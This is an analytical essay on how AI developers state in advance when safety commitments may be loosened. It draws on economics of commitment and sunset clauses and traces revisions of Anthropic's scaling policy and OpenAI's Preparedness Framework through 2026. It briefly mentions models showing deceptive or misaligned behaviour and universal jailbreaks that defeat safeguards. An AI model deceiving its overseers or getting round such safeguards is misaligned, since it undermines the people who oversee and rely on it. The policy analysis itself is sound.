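# Stating in advance when an AI safety commitment may be loosened

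## What a relaxation condition is and why a developer might publish one

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI company, such as to keep a safeguard switched on, to hold a model back from release, or to keep its systems' capabilities within a limit. A relaxation condition is a statement, published in advance, of what would have to be true before the company could loosen that commitment. Loosening is any change that lets the company do what the commitment previously ruled out.

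Suppose a company has a model that can coach a novice through building a biological weapon. The company promises not to release the model until a team of testers has tried hard to extract that coaching and failed. The ban on release is the commitment, and the testers' failure is the condition for lifting it. This example is simplified from the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an introduction to promises of this kind.

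A condition like this could make a later loosening easier for outsiders to check, but it could also give the company an excuse to loosen the commitment. AI companies began publishing detailed safety policies only in September 2023, so part of the evidence on which happens must come from older practices, such as the rules for removing a species from the endangered list.

### The parts of a condition

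A complete condition must first specify which commitment it would relax. Carnegie's full example contains two commitments. The developer may deploy the dangerous model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice out of it. It may store the model only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to steal the weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. Each commitment needs its own evidence, because a company could satisfy the testers and still have a data centre that a thief could get into.

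The evidence in the example comes from red teaming, in which a dedicated team attacks the safeguards and looks for a way through. This would show that protection is stronger, but evidence that the risk is lower could also justify lifting the ban. Carnegie notes that a model that appears dangerous in tests may only have memorised similar tasks. A developer who could show this would have grounds for lifting the ban without adding a safeguard.

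The threshold sets how much evidence is enough, and the example's threshold is loose. It doesn't put numbers on "reliably fail" or "highly unlikely", so two honest testers could disagree about the same results. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, describe how the wording of Germany's fiscal rule became tighter. Until 2010 the government could depart from the rule if there was a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". Since 2010 it has needed a natural disaster or an unusual emergency, outside its control and with a major impact on its finances. People can still argue about what counts as major, but the new wording leaves much less room for disagreement.

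Someone has to judge whether a relaxation condition has been met. In Germany, parliament must approve both the exception and a plan to repay the extra borrowing. In Carnegie's example, the red team, which may come from outside the company, certifies the safeguards only if its own attacks fail. A company may well judge its own evidence honestly, but outsiders can't tell that from its verdict alone.

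Some conditions also have a deadline, either a date by which the developer must produce the evidence or a date on which the commitment ends regardless. Carnegie's example has neither, so the ban lasts as long as the safeguards are missing.

The last part, which is easy to overlook, is what happens when the evidence is missing or unclear. Under Carnegie's wording, the model stays restricted, but only if the company has already accepted that it is dangerous. Before then, a company that has seen only harmless test results has no duty to do anything, even though a model that looks harmless in tests can show the dangerous ability when someone prompts it differently or gives it better tools. Carnegie's remedy is a buffer that makes the safeguards compulsory when tests suggest the ability is near.

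### Clauses that resemble it

An if-then commitment is a promise to add stated safeguards, or stop, if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, called a capability threshold. The same sentence often includes a relaxation condition, because a promise to stop "until" the safeguards are ready also sets when the stop may end. Developers seem to have put more drafting effort into the triggers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, covered the twelve developer policies then in print. Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. METR sorted the contents of the policies under nine headings, none of which is for the evidence that would justify a weaker safeguard.

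All twelve policies did provide for their own revision. A power to amend is another way to loosen a commitment, and if nothing restricts it, it is the broadest one, because the developer can rewrite the commitment or the relaxation condition without having to demonstrate anything. How firmly a condition binds the developer therefore depends on the amendment clause, and a reader who checks only the condition will think it binds more firmly than it does.

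A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. Underhill and Ayres (2022) point out in *Sunsets Are for Suckers* that when the date arrives, those who want to keep the rule have to argue for it, because it expires if nobody acts. Under a relaxation condition, the commitment stays in place by default, so a developer who wants to loosen it has to make the case.

Underhill and Ayres also describe the conditional sunset, under which a law lapses unless it meets a stated test, such as an evaluation showing that it works. They distinguish designs in which passing the test only allows lawmakers to renew the law from those in which it keeps the law in force automatically. Relaxation conditions differ in the same way. Some allow a developer to loosen a commitment once the required evidence exists, but the developer must still decide to do so. Others end the commitment automatically,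 so nobody makes a decision that they would have to explain.

Lawyers have no settled meaning for "reverse sunset clause", though it would be a natural name for a rule that stays until someone shows it is no longer needed. Even "sunset clause" means different things in different fields. In investment treaties, a sunset clause takes effect when a state terminates the treaty and can remain in force afterwards, as Wolters Kluwer's *The EU Termination Agreement and Sunset Clauses* explains. In corporate law, *The Dual-Class Dilemma and the Sunset-Clause Solution* (2025) treats an "event-based" sunset as one way to end share structures with more than one class of stock. Californian drafters use the term "contingent repealer clause". Micheli (2024), in *Inoperability Clause Versus Repealer Clause*, applies it to proposed theft laws that would end if voters approved a rival ballot measure, an event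 that would not show whether the theft laws were still needed.

Here, a reverse sunset clause means, more narrowly, a provision that stays in force until someone shows that a stated condition has been met. Legislators have drafted such provisions without using the name. An amendment offered in the Texas Legislature would keep the former law in effect until the US Supreme Court held every change in the new act constitutional. The Don't Ask, Don't Tell Repeal Act of 2010, which Underhill and Ayres cite, made the end of the ban on openly gay people in the US military conditional on a review by the Department of Defense. Unlike the court in the Texas amendment, which the legislature did not control, the reviewer in the 2010 act was the department that ran the policy.

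### Commitment and flexibility

A developer might write an exit into a promise because the promise may not survive a change of circumstances without one, and a company that has to break its word once may find it easier the second time. But if the exit is too easy, the promise survives any change only because it forbids very little. Economists have studied this choice for half a century, mostly as it applies to governments and savers.

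*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the classic statement of time inconsistency, in which the plan that is best in advance stops being best once other people have acted on their expectations of it. One of its examples is a flood plain where, for the good of society, nobody should build. The government would prefer not to pay for dams there, but once houses exist, protecting them is the sensible choice. People expect this, so they build, and the army engineers follow with the dams. Each decision is the best one available at the time, yet the result is worse than if the government had been unable to give in. Kydland and Prescott stress that policymakers do not have to be "stupid or evil" for this to happen.

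A developer with a finished model is arguably in a similar position. It has spent the training money, customers are waiting, and a release that looked reckless two years earlier may now look reasonable. Anyone who foresees this will trust the promise less from the start. Kydland and Prescott advised adopting rules simple enough that a deviation is obvious and making them slow to change except in emergencies. For instance, they suggested a two-year delay before new fiscal and monetary rules take effect.

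Their argument supports binding oneself in advance, but it is less useful to someone who expects to learn something important later. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) address this problem in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*. They imagine a person who must leave a spending decision to a later self, who will know more about what the money is needed for but will also be tempted to overspend.

In a small example of their model, a saver has 100 to divide between this year and next, and satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending. This year is equally likely to be quiet or to bring a real need, such as a medical bill. Current spending gets a weight of 0.5 in a quiet year and 1.5 in a year of need. When planning in advance, the saver gives next year's spending a weight of 1, but temptation cuts that to 0.5 when the time comes to choose.

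| Arrangement | Spent in a quiet year | Spent in a year of need |
|---|---|---|
| What the saver would choose in advance | 33 | 60 |
| No commitment | 50 | 75 |
| A fixed sum of 50, no exceptions | 50 | 50 |
| A cap of 60 | 50 | 60 |
| A cap of 33, raised to 60 if an outsider confirms the need | 33 | 60 |

With no commitment the saver overspends in both kinds of year. The fixed sum prevents the worst of that but leaves too little for the medical bill. A cap of 60, which amounts to a minimum level of saving, does better than either, though it does nothing about overspending in quiet years. Only the last row matches what the saver wanted in advance, and it is a relaxation condition with a judge. The paper's working version, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), makes the general point: if an outside party could observe and verify the new information, one could write it into the contract, and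 the conflict between commitment and flexibility would disappear. It persists because only the tempted person knows whether the need is real. (Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, later corrected two of the paper's results, on when the best arrangement includes deliberately wasteful penalties. The correction leaves this point alone.)

Halac and Yared add the cost of verification to the model and find that, if it is low enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The agent chooses freely up to the limit and can ask for an audit to go above it. If the audit confirms the need, the agent gets what the need justifies. Auditing everybody is never the best rule, however cheap the audits. When audits cost more, a rule that audits only intermediate requests can sometimes do better, but only if its author can stick to outcomes that look wasteful after the audit.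 For an author who cannot do that, the limit with an escape clause is best whenever auditing is worth doing at all. World trade rules work in roughly this way. Governments set tariffs as they like under an agreed cap and must verify their circumstances to go above it, an arrangement that Beshkar and Bond (2017) analyse in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*.

I think most readers would grant that the direction of the argument carries over to AI, but the exact result depends on two assumptions that AI developers do not satisfy. In Halac and Yared's main model, an audit reveals the truth perfectly, whereas a test of an AI model can miss an ability that better prompting would reveal. Their model also assumes that the rule is written by someone other than the agent it restrains. A developer that writes its own policy is both author and agent, like the saver, and the last row of the table is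 not available to it unless it hands the verification to somebody else.

A more practical reason to publish an exit is that a developer may not make the promise without one. Evidence from legislation weakly supports this. Underhill and Ayres report a study of 1,025 bills from the US Congress of 2007 to 2009, in which 13 per cent of the bills with a time limit became law, compared with 5 per cent of the permanent ones. In their own randomised experiment with 1,639 American adults, adding a sunset clause did not raise overall support for a law. It made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. Underhill and Ayres also note that an exit reduces what a law's supporters can expect to gain from it. Similarly, people who support an AI commitment because they worry about the risk may reasonably value it less once they have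 read how it ends.

### Two rival claims and five questions

One claim is that relaxation conditions let outsiders see whether a loosening is justified. If so, anyone with the published condition and the public evidence should be able to judge a loosening when it happens. Some attempts to loosen should also fail or be delayed because the evidence falls short.

The opposing claim is that conditions give developers a ready excuse to loosen a commitment and make it look temporary from the first day. If this is right, we would expect developers to cite conditions that the evidence does not meet, or to write them so loosely that almost any evidence would meet them. We would also expect people who rely on the commitment to act as if it will end, as the builders in the flood plain did. That example is the closest parallel in the economics literature, though Kydland and Prescott do not make the argument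 about excuses themselves.

Both claims could be wrong about a given case. A developer may use its power to amend a commitment to loosen it without ever looking at the condition, in which case the condition has neither informed anyone nor served as an excuse. Both claims could also be partly right if a condition has a clear threshold for one safeguard and a vague one for another. Asking the same five questions about every case helps to tell these outcomes apart.

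1. **Was the condition public first?** People who write a standard after the event can fit it to what happened. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, argues that a pause rule written in 2020 would have named deceptive or misaligned behaviour as a trigger, and that models have since shown it. That may be so, but nobody can check a rule that nobody wrote.
2. **Could an outsider tell whether the facts met it?** This depends on the threshold and also on access. A precise number is of little use if only the developer sees the measurement.
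3. **Who judged?** The judge may be the developer, a body that the developer pays or appoints, or someone with no stake in the answer.
4. **Did the facts meet it at the time?** Evidence that arrives a year later may show that the decision was lucky. It cannot show that the condition governed it. Scientists who pre-register a study, publishing their measures and analysis before they see the data, face much the same test.
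5. **Did the people who loosened the commitment refer to the condition?** If they cited it and the facts met it, the first claim gains support. If they cited it and the facts did not meet it, the second does. If they said nothing about it, the condition probably played no part in the decision, even where the facts happened to satisfy it.

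## Anthropic's scaling policy and its clauses for loosening, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was the first AI company to publish a policy of if-then commitments. It issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Even the first version described circumstances in which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in response to others' actions. But Anthropic made its largest loosening, in February 2026, by rewriting the policy rather than using the clause it had published for that purpose.

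### The exits in the 2023 text

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale adapted from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Models with more dangerous abilities were assigned higher levels and needed stricter safeguards. Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2 because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or would show early signs of being able to replicate itself.

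Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. It would test for warning signs every three months and whenever "effective compute" rose fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power. If a test found warning signs and the next level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training.

Anthropic could restart training by either putting the safeguards in place or showing that the test had been too cautious and that the model was not close to the next level. A test counted as too cautious if it left a margin of more than six times in effective compute before the real danger. In that case, Anthropic would have to write new tests and get its board to approve the revised policy before training resumed. None of the later conditions for loosening includes a number, but this condition is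 weakened by the fact that Anthropic would have measured the margin itself.

A footnote allowed that a model at ASL-3 might later drop to ASL-2 if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, or if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere. Anthropic excluded information that people could get from other companies' language models, because counting it would invite a "race to the bottom".

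In the first version, Anthropic also wrote that it could envisage substantially loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a case where a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and where AI would help with the defence. Anthropic said it would act only in consultation with governments and would present the case publicly as far as it could.

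That threshold is high, and a commercial rival with poor safeguards would plainly not have met it. But it is not exact. The rogue state is only an example, so another kind of emergency might also qualify. Anthropic's board would have had to approve the change, so the company would have judged its own emergency after hearing from governments.

### The competitor clause

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the emergency exit with a competitor clause, which remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite. The clause applied if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without safeguards equivalent to Anthropic's, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger (an argument from marginal risk), it "might decide to lower the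 Required Safeguards". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

The October 2024 clause was much broader than the one it replaced. An ordinary competitor could trigger it, even if no catastrophe was imminent. In 2023 Anthropic had refused to count rivals' models as a reason for weaker safeguards, but the new clause named them as one. It also lightened Anthropic's duties to acknowledging the risk and lobbying one government after acting, whereas the earlier clause had required it to consult governments beforehand and argue publicly for the loosening. Anthropic's change log lists eleven notable changes for that month, and the new clause is not among them.

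In 2023, METR suggested a stricter escape clause to developers than the one Anthropic used. It would have let a developer carry on only after exhausting other ways to prevent the risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's clause put the lobbying after the loosening and did not require such a blunt admission. Holden Karnofsky (2026) quotes METR's clause in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, which he led. He worked with METR on the original idea of scaling policies, wrote the Carnegie introduction to if-then commitments, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025.

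The competitor clause was a footnote to the rule on amending the policy. That rule had the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of the policy) propose changes, and the board approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body. The rule did not limit amendments to the situation in the footnote, so Anthropic could have amended the policy in that situation even without the clause.

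### Loosening by amendment, 2024 and 2025

Anthropic used that broader power several times before 2026. The 2023 policy had fixed some tests for dangerous capabilities in advance. For example, a model reached ASL-3 for autonomy if it succeeded at half of a listed set of tasks. The October 2024 revision, version 2.0, instead required staff to make an affirmative case, backed by evidence, that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

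This made the policy tougher in one respect. If Anthropic could not make the case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold, it had to act as though the model had passed it, so missing evidence counted against release. But the policy also became harder for outsiders to check. Anyone given the results could compare a success rate with 50 per cent, whereas the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to judge whether a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

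The same revision turned the autonomy threshold into a checkpoint, so reaching it would prompt more testing but no longer automatically require stricter safeguards. It also doubled the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed sixfold margin. In its log of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the margin. It judged the added risk to be minimal, which is easy to believe for the three-day delay. In both cases, though, the company relaxed a requirement after missing it.

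In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It instead committed only to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. The revision added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes. It also split the existing threshold for AI research into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research work and a higher one for dramatically speeding up AI progress. It left the safeguards for the weapons threshold and the higher research level largely undefined.

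Two months later Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which concerns theft of the model weights. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it covered. Anthropic now excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones, a term that included anyone who had lasting access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

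Anthropic said that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests, than from theft. This may well be sound, but it is an argument about how much protection the risk requires. It does not rest on stronger safeguards or new evidence of lower risk, and no published condition had covered it. Karnofsky later wrote that some people had understood the standard to cover technically skilled staff with authorised access, which would have been unrealistic in the time available. Feasibility may therefore have mattered as well as the threat analysis.

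In the same month, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It could no longer make a good enough case that the model posed a low risk of giving a novice significant help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. That was enough under the policy to apply the safeguards, even though Anthropic had not concluded that the model could give such help. The safeguards included misuse classifiers, which are separate models that detect and block dangerous requests or answers.

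The rules of version 2.2 also implied that a model could return to ASL-2 if comprehensive testing showed it to be far enough below the thresholds. This required mapping the likely threats, testing a version of the model without its safety training, giving testers the resources of a realistic attacker, and forecasting how much further training might add. Karnofsky reported that nine months later Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high or that it was low, despite running a large randomised trial, and the safeguards stayed in place.

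This is the best evidence in the policy's history that written conditions restrain a developer. When the evidence was unclear, the default required caution. It is a limited test, though, because nothing indicates that Anthropic was trying to remove the safeguards, and by its own account they had proved affordable.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not meet the ASL-3 standard, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training of any comparable or stronger model until the security standard was in place.

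Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains no general duty of that kind. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In the rewrite, Anthropic promised to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections already in use. It also made new commitments to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead with them, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The Roadmap would list goals that Anthropic would grade itself against but did not regard as hard commitments. Anthropic promised to strive not to weaken a Roadmap goal simply because it had failed to reach it, which is unusual because developers seldom say in advance which reasons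 for loosening would be bad.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in the post announcing it. The first was that capability thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Longer studies took so much time that stronger models were out before they finished. The thresholds for automated research were also becoming ambiguous. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but conceded that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

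The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and the political mood had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that a single company might find the safeguards for higher levels impossible to achieve. Anthropic's example was SL5, a security standard from the research organisation RAND that is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers, and which RAND calls "currently not possible". This example is more extreme than the argument needs, because Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4, one level lower. Anthropic wrote that it could have avoided the problem by defining the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that it had rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

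Karnofsky also points out that the earlier policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He thought this could be extremely damaging to the company, and he describes enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove it, and the rewrite did so by dropping the required pause or slowdown.

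Another remedy was to have outsiders assess the models. The pressure was so strong because the assessors worked for the company that would have had to pause. Outside review would have relieved some of that pressure while keeping the requirement to pause. Karnofsky responds to proposals for mandatory outside review by saying that suitable reviewers are hard to find and the practice is still experimental, but that Anthropic is working towards it.

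### Whether the old condition was met

None of the three reasons is the condition in the competitor clause. Anthropic did not invoke the clause in the new policy or the announcement, and it did not claim that any rival had met the condition. In version 3.0, it even described its earlier policy as demanding safeguards "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", although the competitor clause had allowed for the possibility that they would not.

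In the new policy, Anthropic made the related argument that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others pressed on without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. This situation is different from the one in the old condition, so the quoted words are not an admission that the old condition was unmet.

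| | Condition in the competitor clause | Situation feared in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What rivals do | At least one passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Others go on training and deploying without strong safeguards |
| What the careful developer does | Nothing in particular | Pauses to add safeguards |
| Harm | The rival poses a serious risk to the world | The world may be less safe than if nobody had paused |

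The feared situation can arise only if some developer has paused. The old condition might have been met without any pause, if a rival had passed a threshold with weak safeguards in 2025 while every developer, including Anthropic, kept working. The old condition also covered a rival that was only about to pass a threshold.

Other evidence on whether the clause's conditions were met is mixed. Anthropic wrote that "some" companies had adopted classifiers against biological weapons similar to its own, which suggests that others had not. But the clause also required a rival to be at or near a capability threshold, and Anthropic was struggling to say whether its own models had reached one. The clause also required a serious risk to the world, and Karnofsky wrote on the day of the rewrite that he did not think the catastrophic risk from current systems was high. He was not applying the clause, but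 his view makes it hard to imagine a confident finding that this condition was met.

The public record does not show whether the condition held in February 2026, and Anthropic never said that it did. Anthropic had published the condition before it loosened the commitment, but the condition had no measurable threshold, and Anthropic was to judge for itself whether it was met. Anthropic loosened the commitment by using its power to amend the policy, without relying on the condition.

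Karnofsky discusses whether Anthropic could have drafted the new policy and held it back until it had to invoke the "escape clause". He does not think this would obviously have been wrong, but he leans against it because staff would have been working to two incompatible plans. He also doubts that invoking the clause would have alarmed anybody. He thinks a principled revision sends a better message, and fears that invoking the clause would have taught other developers that they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient enough.

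Rivals might not see the difference. A developer that loosens its policy before the condition is met also shows them that the condition need not be met. Under the clause, Anthropic would at least have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk when it loosened its policy.

Parts of those duties survive in the rules for Risk Reports in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). If Anthropic judges that the industry's systems pose a high absolute risk, and justifies going ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, the report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors. It must also describe what Anthropic did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This is stricter than the old clause, under which Anthropic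 only had to consult the Trust.

### The dispute over what Anthropic had promised

Karnofsky's main defence is that the policy was never as rigid as people thought. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise it, and had always warned in the policy that it might remove key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and he held Anthropic responsible for that impression. He wanted people to judge a revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening.

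The first half of this defence is correct, since the 2023 text has a procedure for updates and describes the document as something that would change. The second half is correct only from October 2024. The 2023 exit was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state on the way to causing a global catastrophe. Nothing in the 2023 text indicated that the commitments depended on competitors making similar ones, and a footnote ruled out using other companies' models to excuse Anthropic's.

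Critics replied that Anthropic's own staff had described the policy as binding. One recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had said it tied the company to the mast and had contrasted it with vaguer assurances about not advancing the frontier of AI. Another said that people had made career decisions based on the promise to pause. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. An Anthropic employee argued that the text had been clear about when the company would pause, and that whether the company might later change the text was a separate question. The critics rejected this distinction because they thought a promise to pause under stated conditions was worth little if the company could rewrite the conditions.

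Outsiders cannot check these recollections of private conversations, but the published text supports the critics' reading without them. Anthropic put its commitment to pause in bold type in 2023. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it said it expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". A reasonable person could have concluded that the duty to pause would stay while the details changed.

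One commenter under Karnofsky's post had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, and was sadder that Karnofsky seemed to be shirking responsibility over government regulation, as the commenter thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been doing for a while. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, narrowly supported the update in its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but it was concerned that other developers would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures.

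The competitor clause served as a kind of excuse, though a weaker one than critics of such clauses usually fear. Karnofsky cited its existence to show that people had been warned, but nobody claimed that its condition had been met. A clause can serve as a warning even if its condition is never met, and a vague condition in a footnote works about as well for this as a precise one.

### Delay only with a lead: Appendix A

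Anthropic kept some duties to delay in version 3.0 and placed them in an appendix on competitors. These duties apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic may have to delay in two situations.

In the first, Anthropic has developed such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment as needed to get one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It must then match or exceed their overall standard, and delay until it does. (A third provision asks Anthropic to make a significant effort to copy a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable,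 but does not necessarily require a delay.)

Neither duty applies if one competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Karnofsky believes the industry is in much this situation, with some companies not far behind the frontier that would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Appendix A also reverses the burden of proof in the competitor clause. That clause required Anthropic to maintain safeguards by default, though a careless rival could release it from the duty. Now Anthropic has no duty by default, and one arises only if it has strong evidence about its rivals.

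Under the first duty, the delay lasts until Anthropic can make its safety argument, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is a relaxation condition, but it depends on Anthropic's position in the race, so the delay could end even if the model is no less dangerous than when the delay began.

If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, further delay by Anthropic may protect nobody, and Anthropic could lose whatever influence comes with being ahead. The exit is therefore consistent with reasoning from marginal risk, but it has two peculiarities that its drafters could have avoided.

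Anthropic's duty to delay has two problems. First, delaying tends to bring about the condition that ends the duty. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead and regards a three-month lead as significant. If it stops and its rivals keep their pace, the duty ends after about five months, regardless of progress on safety. Second, starting and ending a delay require different standards of proof. Anthropic has to delay only if it has "clear evidence" that nobody else is close, but it may resume once it stops believing it has a significant lead. Requiring clear evidence for resuming too would have made the exit harder to abuse.

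Outsiders could hardly check either judgement. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to know which situation applies and will have to use its best judgement. Karnofsky makes the same point about competitors' unreleased models. He says he sees the appendix as a signal of intentions, with fairly small benefits and drawbacks, which seems right as a description of what the text can enforce.

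Anthropic has also changed its definition of a "highly capable" model. In February 2026 it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. By July the threshold was crossed if either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress had doubled in speed for reasons plausibly due to automation. Anthropic also clarified in July that the threshold would not be crossed if progress were steady or slowing, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic published each change with an explanation, and wrote that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July clarification, AI could be doing a great deal of the research before any duty in Appendix A to delay begins.

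Other revisions that spring added caution, or at least more oversight. In April Anthropic added a statement that it remained free to pause in situations the appendix does not cover and would strongly consider doing so. It did hold models back later in the year, but the statement contains no commitment that outsiders could hold it to. A second April revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an external review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewer. Reviewers may publish their disagreements with Anthropic's reasoning, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to go ahead. Anthropic can end a delay without any outsider agreeing that the lead has gone.

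## OpenAI's clause on rivals with weaker safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also allows the company to weaken its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones, but on stricter terms than Anthropic's competitor clause. The framework is the second version of a safety policy that OpenAI first published in December 2023. OpenAI appears never to have used the clause, but in August 2026 it had to apply another part of the framework because it could not rule out that a new model, Astra, had reached the policy's highest level of danger.

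The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new route to severe harm. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Before release, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs them during development too. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

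### The four requirements

If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's, the clause lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in that capability area, provided it meets four requirements.

OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this. If the rival's model is on the market, outsiders could check much of this themselves by testing its capabilities and then attacking its safeguards with the methods they use on OpenAI's. If the rival has only developed the system, most of the evidence is inside the rival company. The framework covers both cases, but the post announcing it, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only releases. Neither text defines "comparable". A rival might refuse fewer dangerous requests but check its users' identities more strictly, and OpenAI counts both refusals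 and identity checks as legitimate safeguards.

OpenAI must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly. This is the easiest requirement to check, because anyone can see whether OpenAI has made a statement. But the framework does not require OpenAI to name the rival, describe the weakened safeguard or publish the evidence. The timing is also unclear, because the announcement implies that OpenAI would acknowledge the change before making it, while the framework could be read as allowing both at once.

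The least clear requirement is that OpenAI must assess that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Good evidence would be an estimate of the risk with and without the change that accounts for how other developers would respond. OpenAI does not say how large an increase would be meaningful, or whether its assessment would include those responses. The wording also requires only OpenAI's own assessment, so the company could meet the requirement with an estimate that nobody else has seen and that later proves wrong.

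Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to validate that claim. It could do this by running the same attacks against both systems and publishing the results. This is the only one of the four conditions that requires OpenAI to share evidence, but OpenAI does not specify who would receive it or how much more protective its safeguards must be. If the rival blocked 50 per cent of harmful requests, OpenAI could apparently comply by blocking 51 per cent. The minimum would also fall if the rival weakened its safeguards further.

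Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions by a less visible route as well. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence about rivals' safeguards. It does not have to announce how much weight this carried. A careless rival could therefore lower the level of protection that OpenAI regards as sufficient without OpenAI ever invoking the clause. (OpenAI is stricter when it measures biological capability. It compares the help a model gives to novices with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's newer model cannot make its own look harmless.)

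### Marginal risk in numbers

The case for the clause rests on marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds to what others' systems already create. OpenAI's safeguards can only stop people from misusing OpenAI's models. Once a rival offers the same dangerous help with weak protection, strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm but still hinder legitimate users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns, for example, that the extra checks on that model can slow or stop defensive security work.

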